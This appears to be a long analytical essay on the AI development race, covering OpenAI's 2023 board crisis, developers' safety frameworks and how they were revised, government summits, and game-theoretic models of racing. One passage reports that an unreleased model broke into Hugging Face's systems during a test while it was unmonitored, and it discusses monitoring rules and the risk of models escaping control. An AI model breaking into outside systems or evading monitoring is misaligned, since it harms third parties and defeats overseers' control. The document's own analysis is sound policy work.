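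| | Power on paper | Power in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Could fire the chief executive and put the mission before profit | Could not keep the staff after using that power |
| Microsoft | Had no seat on the board | Could hire the whole company and still use its technology |
| Other investors | Could not overrule the board | Could press for Altman's return and threaten the value of staff shares |
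| Employees | Had no vote | Could leave together |

The staff's threat to leave worked because Microsoft's job offer made it safe to carry out. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps some shares, but loses much less if 700 colleagues are leaving too and another company is ready to hire them all. The staff faced something like a stag hunt, in which joining is worthwhile only if enough others join. The job offer and the growing list of names, which everyone could see, gave them the assurance they needed to solve, in a weekend, the kind of coordination problem that developers have not solved in years.

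Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's researchers also undermined the board's most drastic option, closing the company. Closing OpenAI might have slowed the race if its researchers had scattered, but with Microsoft ready to take them, it would have moved their work to a company with no nonprofit board. Nadella made a similar point about the technology when he testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear."

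Microsoft's influence continued after Altman's return. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about candidates for the new board, and Nadella objected to two who had ties to competitors, GeekWire reports. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined. Nadella pointed out that the board could have ignored his advice. That was legally true, but after November the directors knew what could happen if they surprised their largest investor.

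The crisis shows that the legal power to stop a company was not enough when its employees and funding could go elsewhere. It does not show that the board was right to fire Altman. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he never spoke to several of the people named in his memo. A board with a well-documented case and a public explanation might have kept more of the staff.

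### A promise of one-fifth

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made the most specific promise about safety research of any developer up to that point. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

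*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never came close to getting that share. The team received much less through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Its researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each year, or very little until the last year. The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year as of July 2023 and that its supply doubled every year after that, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

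| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

The promise attracted researchers and publicity as if it meant one-fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, but it covered only one-fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. Even on the most generous reading, that comes to about 5 percent of the total. On the least generous reading, nobody could have proved a breach until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the *problem* of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

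Sutskever never returned to work after the board crisis, and he left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded Leike's team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, said he left because he had a research idea that seemed better suited to a new company.

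Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to do that mainly by rigorously testing the models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. This strategy is defensible and resembles Amodei's view that researchers learn most from capable systems, but it doesn't explain why the company announced a four-year programme and closed the team responsible after ten months.

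Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power became worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough influence to argue for more. That suggests the team's work became a lower priority inside the company. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would suggest that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority. Rival developers also released strong models during those months, so competition may have added to the pressure, but it can't be the whole explanation if the team was short of computing power from the beginning.

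### How a goal gives way

An organisation can drift from its goal without anyone deciding to abandon it. Four mechanisms contributed to such drift at OpenAI, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

OpenAI's need for outside capital to keep up in the AI race is the best documented. When the judge in Musk's lawsuit asked Sutskever whether AI could become powerful without a lot of money, he said it was the difference between an ant and a cat, and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, was worried about falling behind too. In 2022 Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft. In January 2023 Microsoft's president sent its board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment.

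Employees had a similar interest because they owned shares. CNBC (2023) reported that when the board fired Altman, employees were about to sell some of their stock in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. That night the deal looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. The letter was therefore in the signatories' financial interest, though it can't show how many signed for that reason. Some were loyal to Altman, and the board had given little explanation for firing him. Sutskever said he hadn't been worried about his own shares.

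Equity could also keep critics quiet, because OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause to take anyone's shares, that he had not known about it and was embarrassed by it, and that he would have it changed. Markov was one of twelve former employees who supported Musk's case in a 2025 court filing, although he told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI stock.

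Selection works more slowly. Researchers who think the company is moving too fast are more likely to leave, so those who stay are on average more comfortable with the pace. For example, a company might have 100 employees, 20 of whom want to slow down. If 30 percent of that group and 10 percent of the others leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the cautious group's share falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent in three years without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic's founders had already left OpenAI by 2021. At least six other safety researchers left in the months around Leike's resignation, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

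Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, told the court that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team too. The company offered its members other jobs, but she didn't see one that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. Her case shows how a company can lose critics without anyone pushing them out. Such departures can also feed the race, since some of those who leave start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did and as Sutskever did in 2024 with Safe Superintelligence.

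The last mechanism is that measurable short-term targets tend to displace vague long-term ones. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that if an organisation rewards the tasks it can measure, people put less effort into the tasks it can't. Google's managers gave their staff a conference in May to work towards. At OpenAI, a product team could tie its request for chips to a launch date, while the Superalignment team was asking for resources to solve a problem that might not arise for years. Managers decided between such requests every quarter, but the promise covered four years and didn't specify how much was due in any one year. If it had set a fixed number of processor-hours each quarter, everyone in the budget meeting could at least have seen when the company was falling behind.

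## Written safety promises and the conditions attached to them, 2023–2026

OpenAI's promise of computing power had no schedule and no agreed way of counting it, so nobody could say when the company had broken the promise. Later in 2023, developers began to publish more exact promises. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises not to train or release a model with that capability until specified safeguards are in place. People in the field call these if-then commitments, and a document that collects them a safety framework. The company usually sets the capability threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

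A promise like this eases the commitment problem only if outsiders can tell when the trigger has been met, see what the company does next, and penalize it for doing nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 more than pacing whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty for breaking a promise to pace has to exceed 1. Suppose a developer publicly caught breaking its promise would lose staff, customers and trust worth 3. If there is a 60 percent chance that outsiders agree the trigger was met, and a 50 percent chance that they find out what the developer did, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.9, and the developer still gains by breaking the promise. A clearer trigger that raised the 60 percent to 80 would bring the expected penalty to 1.2, which is more than the developer gains by racing.

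### Five promises in ten months

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. None of the commitments required a company to stop developing or releasing a model. They covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Eight more companies signed a version in September that covered models more powerful than each company's own best, and Apple signed in July 2024.

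In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

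OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from Low to Critical on several kinds of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write their own frameworks.

| Promise | What sets it off | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A model beyond the frontier of the time | Tests it, reports on it and guards its weights |
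| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its tests show that a model is reaching the next level | Adds safeguards, or pauses |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A rating of High or Critical | Withholds release (High) or stops development (Critical) until safeguards lower the rating |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model nears a "critical capability level" | Draws up a response from graded security and release measures |
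| Seoul, May 2024 | A limit that each company sets for itself | Does not build or release the model if it can't keep the risk below the limit |

The Seoul promise came closest to a common rule, because rivals such as OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu made it at the same time. But each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, so two signatories could both keep the promise while taking very different levels of care.

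### What outsiders can grade

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024.

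OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent, and the average was 53.3. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average on that commitment as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other numbers, since no company scored on all three questions.

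A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Still, at least one company had published enough to score on each security question, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that produced neither received the points automatically. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team that year. The researchers did not count press reports, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had also done the opposite. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

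The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show they were kept, apply only to companies they make sense for, and require companies to publish what they did. The next large voluntary agreement in the United States, the White House Accord, came in September 2026.

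The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts reads public documents and companies' answers to a survey, then gives letter grades in six areas. Of the eight companies graded in the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest with a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's.

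OpenAI could score 83 percent and also get a C+ because Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises, while the institute's panel measured them against what the experts considered adequate. A company that promises little can keep its promises and still get a D. The experts set the grades, but the institute campaigns for slower development, which may affect its choice of questions.

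Both studies rely largely on what companies choose to reveal. Neither could check how a company divided its computing power, or whether a model had passed a danger threshold months before release. Outside assessors with access inside the company could help check both. OpenAI began to admit such assessors in November 2026, when it announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

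### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, narrowing the capabilities it tracked to three areas and dropping political persuasion. It also added an exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

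The argument for the exception is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to provide them, and still loses some legitimate customers. This argument is reasonable when the second model offers nothing new, but less convincing when the dangers add up. For example, a rival's badly guarded model does not make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape the company's control.

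Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. One objection is that such a clause lets the least careful company set the standard. If three developers' safeguards block 95, 90 and 50 percent of misuse attempts and the third developer releases its model, the first two could weaken their safeguards to 65 and 60 percent and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

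The exception that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a careless developer is also a poor deterrent. In a repeated race, the prospect of retaliation gives developers a reason not to cut corners first. But the careless developer loses little when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, because most of the added danger falls on the public.

Google DeepMind had put a similar reservation into its own framework two months earlier. It wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless everyone uses them, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

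### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise to pause made little allowance for rivals. The 2023 policy said only that the company might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The 2024 version added, in a footnote, that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable ones. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research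 and influence events. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that AI that could automate the work of top research teams have security strong enough to stop well-funded state attackers. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

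An appendix replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or that has dramatically sped up AI progress.

| | Every serious rival has a strong safety case | At least one rival does not |
|---|---|---|
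| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delays until it has a strong safety case | Delays until it has a strong safety case |
| The race is close | Delays until its safety matches its rivals' | No promise to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise for the situation that worries race theorists most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety furthest when they are nearly level and each strongly fears the other winning. Even Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant, and a long delay would shrink that lead.

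There is still a good case for the change. A company that paused alone in a close race would get the payoff of 0, and rivals who understood this would never have relied on its promise to pause. Dropping promises it might not keep could make Anthropic's remaining promises more believable. The company also added checks. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing risks that rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's mission, must both approve. It must also publish a comparison with its competitors' safeguards and an account of what it did to encourage regulation.

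But the old promise was useful even if rivals doubted it, because Anthropic's staff and outsiders could judge the company's conduct against it. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of things that made him ask what Anthropic had become, and described it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with his own list, which included aggressively filtering biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

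Anthropic's reasons support two of the three explanations for racing. Its complaint that developers with weak protections would set the pace is that of a developer whose rivals force it to race. Its worry that responsible developers would lose their influence assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. An outsider can't tell from the policy how much weight each reason had.

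Later revisions did not restore the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might consider a pause even when none of the listed conditions applied, and in the July text it said that it "would strongly consider" one. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That pledge is broader than anything in the appendix, but it takes effect only if the company changes its mind, which outsiders cannot observe.

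### A pledge among three developers

All these clauses are conditional pledges. Whether they can produce restraint depends on who has to join and what each developer can see.

In a stag hunt with three developers, A, B and C, each gets 3 if all of them pace. If only one races, it gets 2, and if more than one races, each racer gets 1. A developer that paces while another races gets 0. Without a pledge, A does better by pacing only if it is more than 50 percent sure that both rivals will pace. If the rivals choose independently, A must be about 71 percent sure of each one, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. With four rivals, A would need to be 84 percent sure of each.

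Now suppose the developers can see immediately who is pacing, and each may pledge to pace for as long as the other two do. A's payoffs are:

| What B and C do | A always races | A always paces | A pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledge | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One pledges and one races | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, pledging is as good for A as its best alternative, so A can pledge without trusting anyone. If all three pledge, they all pace. Slow detection does limited harm in a stag hunt, because a cheat gets only 2 instead of 3 until the others notice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheat would get 4 until they noticed, so the pledge could fail.

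The middle row shows the weakness. If C refuses, the pledges of A and B never take effect, and everyone gets 1. When everyone expects C to refuse, a developer that wants to race can sign as readily as one that wants to pace, because neither expects the pledge to bind it. A sincere signatory would try to bring C in, perhaps by supporting a law that covers it, whereas an insincere one would be glad that C stays out.

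Pledges can also fail even when no developer refuses to take part. Anthropic has pledged to match its rivals' safety in a close race once it has strong evidence that all of them have a strong safety case. If all three developers made the same pledge, each would wait for the other two. They could avoid this by agreeing to start together on a fixed date if all of them have signed by then.

A demanding standard of evidence makes the condition harder to meet. If every rival is careful but each has only an 80 percent chance of proving it to A, A's condition is met 64 percent of the time with two rivals and 33 percent of the time with five. Limiting the pledge to rivals near the frontier helps, and Anthropic's version counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or will soon develop one. But Anthropic decides which companies those are. It admits that it will often lack the information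 to know whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgement.

The appendix contains one weaker commitment that avoids most of these problems. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The commitment doesn't require every rival to join, but Anthropic does not promise to delay a model to meet it. Inexpensive precautions could spread this way without slowing any developer down.

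### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in 1977. Their examples include a government that promises not to protect houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there anyway, the government will want to build dams.

A developer can sincerely promise to pause and later have reason to break that promise. Suppose that in 2023 the promise is worth 5 units to the developer in recruits and goodwill. The developer sees a 20 percent chance that it will ever have to pause, and pausing would lose it 10 units. The expected loss is only 2, so it makes the promise and means it. By 2026 the company is ten times larger and the condition for pausing is met. Pausing would now lose it 100 units, while breaking the promise would lose it perhaps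 30 in trust. It has already received the 5 units of benefit from making the promise. A company that weighs only these losses will break the promise or rewrite it.

Pausing AI development has become much more expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion soon after it listed its shares in November 2026. If a pause lowered the share price by 1 percent, shareholders would lose about $13 billion. Anthropic still postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks that month, which Amodei called a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk.

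Anthropic's changelog shows that a company can change its safety rules when the time comes to meet them. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In mid-May it exempted its third level from protecting against sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, before the situation it feared had arisen.

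Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of the 2025 changes. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that few employees could steal a model anyway. A company also learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it, so even a sincere company would make many of its revisions then. The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. Over the years Anthropic added several danger thresholds, reports and internal checks. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, removed a fixed safety margin, weakened some security requirements and dropped its promise to pause. On the whole, Anthropic added disclosure requirements and removed commitments that could have forced a delay, as one would expect if time inconsistency were at work.

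Anthropic has also acknowledged that the trigger for its remaining promises, "dramatic acceleration", has "proven difficult to operationalize". The term means twice the previous rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If models' effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. Claude could therefore do a large share of Anthropic's research without activating any promise to delay.

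In August 2026, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the most serious trigger in its framework. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI paused work on Astra, interrupted about two weeks of training, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It accepted these delays despite close competition, which counts against the view that its framework was only for show.

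But the framework had not stopped an unreleased OpenAI model from breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger that depends on a company's own forecast of danger fails when the forecast is wrong, even if the company made it in good faith.

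OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The first concrete change tightened the rules by making continuous monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on OpenAI's most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power each run requires. On the same chips, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks, so a rival that skipped the monitoring would finish about two weeks sooner. OpenAI can repeal the rule at any time.

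Companies have less trouble keeping promises that don't slow them down. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October, almost three months early. It graded the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for an outside reviewer to check.

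Legislators have tried to make frameworks harder to abandon. GovAI notes that the company frameworks served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company can therefore be fined for breaking its own rules, which gives it a reason to write fewer. Anthropic now addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than the policy and says it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A law can prevent companies from writing weak frameworks only if it also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain.

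## Governments in the race, 2023–2026

Only a government can set a minimum safety standard by law, but the governments with the most capable developers want those developers to win. Since 2023 their leaders have described the dangers of AI in much the same terms as company executives, and have been about as slow to act.

### Four summits

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States also announced public institutes to test such models. Three more summits followed.

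| Summit | What governments declared | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | None of the 28 countries present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion are equal goals | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | The United States and Britain |
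| New Delhi, February 2026 | More countries should share in AI's benefits | The United States signed, but rejected global governance of AI |

The ministers at Seoul agreed to define, before the Paris summit, the point at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, so the companies that had made promises at Seoul never got a common limit from governments.

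For the Paris summit, the organisers changed "safety" in the name to "action", and President Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain's objection was that the statement included too little about national security and how global governance would work. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

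More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China. That total isn't comparable with Bletchley's, because Bletchley was a smaller meeting. The United States signed in New Delhi even as its delegation was rejecting global governance. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about access to AI and economic growth. Signing it required as little of governments as signing the one-sentence statement on extinction had required of company leaders in 2023.

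The summits produced a network of testing institutes and an international scientific report on AI risks, but no limit on what a developer may build.

### How the two races feed each other

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes it harder to discuss the risks openly, and it can start a real race by convincing a country that its rivals have already begun. A real race increases the pressure to cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

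By contrast, the idea of a race with China took hold in American politics, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

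Companies and governments each cite the other's race as a reason to continue their own. A developer says it can't slow down because China would overtake the United States. The government then says it can't restrain its developers because the country would lose its lead. Without a common rule, each developer also worries about its domestic competitors, so it speeds up, and people in Beijing see American companies racing. If China speeds up in response, that confirms the companies' original warning about China.

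A national rule would slow every American developer equally, so none would fall behind another, and China would be the only serious rival left. How much Chinese competition matters then depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead were nine months, for example, a rule that delayed American developers by three months would leave six. A developer that cites China as a reason to oppose any rule therefore needs to show that the lead is very small or that the rule would cause a very long delay.

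The US government's conduct also weakens the argument. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it lets Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI processor, to Chinese buyers under licence. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But if the US can keep its lead while selling these chips to China, it could probably also keep it under some safety rules.

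### Is China racing for the same goal?

China clearly competes in AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that its government is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the United States does. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest a rush to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying about the race comes from the technology industry, which is better informed than the public and has a financial interest in people fearing that the nation will suffer if the industry falls behind. Some of the people lobbying probably believe what they say.

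China's official plans fit this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly set targets for using AI across the economy. But as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is limited to what China does in public, and a secret programme would leave little trace there. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. Regardless of the government's aims, some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, have named AGI as their goal.

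Chinese intentions could also change. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A government content to spread existing AI through its factories might well change course if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. The evidence so far suggests that China is not rushing to build superintelligence, but American policy could prompt it to start.

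### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two governments could race even if both expected to lose by it. In his model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*, and the other gets a share *S* of the value. The AGI is safe with probability *p* = π(τ), which rises with τ, the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both states lose *D*.

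- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose *S* is 0.2, *p* is 0.8, *D* is 20, *I* is 1 and *V* is 5. The leader expects 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, and the follower expects 0.8 − 4 = −3.2. If neither deploys, both get 0. A state that is sure its rival will deploy expects to do 1.4 better by going first, but still worse than if nobody had built AGI.

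A worse disaster doesn't change that margin, because the loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. If *D* doubles to 40, the leader expects −5.8 and the follower −7.2, and the difference is still 1.4. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can hope to avoid the destruction, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. A state that holds back in the AGI race is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

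Going first is better than going second once *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), which is 2.08 here. Going first is better than nobody deploying only once *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*p*), which is 7.81. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold from 7.81 to 14.06 but doesn't change the lower one, so a greater danger makes the region larger. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that the region exists whenever *D* exceeds *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)), which is only 1.67 with these numbers. Tan gives a different condition, but it doesn't follow from his two thresholds.

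Tan's comparison omits an important option, no deployment at all, which both states would prefer. To include it, suppose that each state has an even chance of going first if both race. The size of the prize then determines which game they are playing.

| Prize (*V*) | Deploys first | Comes second | Each expects if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.36 | −3.84 | −4.10 | Nobody wants to race |
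| 5 | −1.80 | −3.20 | −2.50 | Stag hunt |
| 9 | 0.76 | −2.56 | −0.90 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | 2.68 | −2.08 | 0.30 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is a stag hunt. With a prize of 5, a state does better to hold back if it is more than 28 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. If the disaster is twice as bad, 11 percent is enough. A larger disaster can therefore deter a state that is unsure whether its rival will deploy, but not one that is certain it will.

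Tan gets a bleaker result because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, looks at the choice before the race begins. According to Tan, it finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of being first. Mutual restraint also becomes stable in the table when the prize falls from 9 to 5. So the two papers differ less on the payoffs than on whether either state can still expect the other to stop.

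In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that restraint is possible. A laggard sometimes holds back until it catches up, which gives the leader time for safety work without any agreement. In Tan's model, the leader gets that time only if it can verify that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. Tan thinks verification would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint at the end, when the laggard sees that it is about to lose.

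Tan therefore wants to combine verification with a promise to share the prize. With a prize of 5, raising the follower's share from 20 to 37.5 percent would be enough to remove the advantage of going first. He also proposes that a state deposit collateral, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. For the state's decision to serve both states' interests, the penalty would have to be twice the loss from a disaster. In this example the penalty would be 40, eight times the prize, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay it.

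Kapelko objects that no world authority exists to impose such measures. He proposes a voluntary broker instead. It would help developers share data and computing power, and it would spend its fees on safety research. But the sharing would speed up the race, and he shows that the scheme could backfire if the research it funded also made AI more capable.

### The case for winning, and against trying

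Tan's payoffs change if each state believes it would be more careful than the other. Suppose each gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's only 60 percent. Coming second is now worth 0.6 − 8 = −7.4, so the advantage of coming first rises from 1.4 to 5.6. To hold back, a state would have to be 61 percent sure that its rival would too, up from 28 percent. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Both states may feel it, though they can't both be right about who is more careful.

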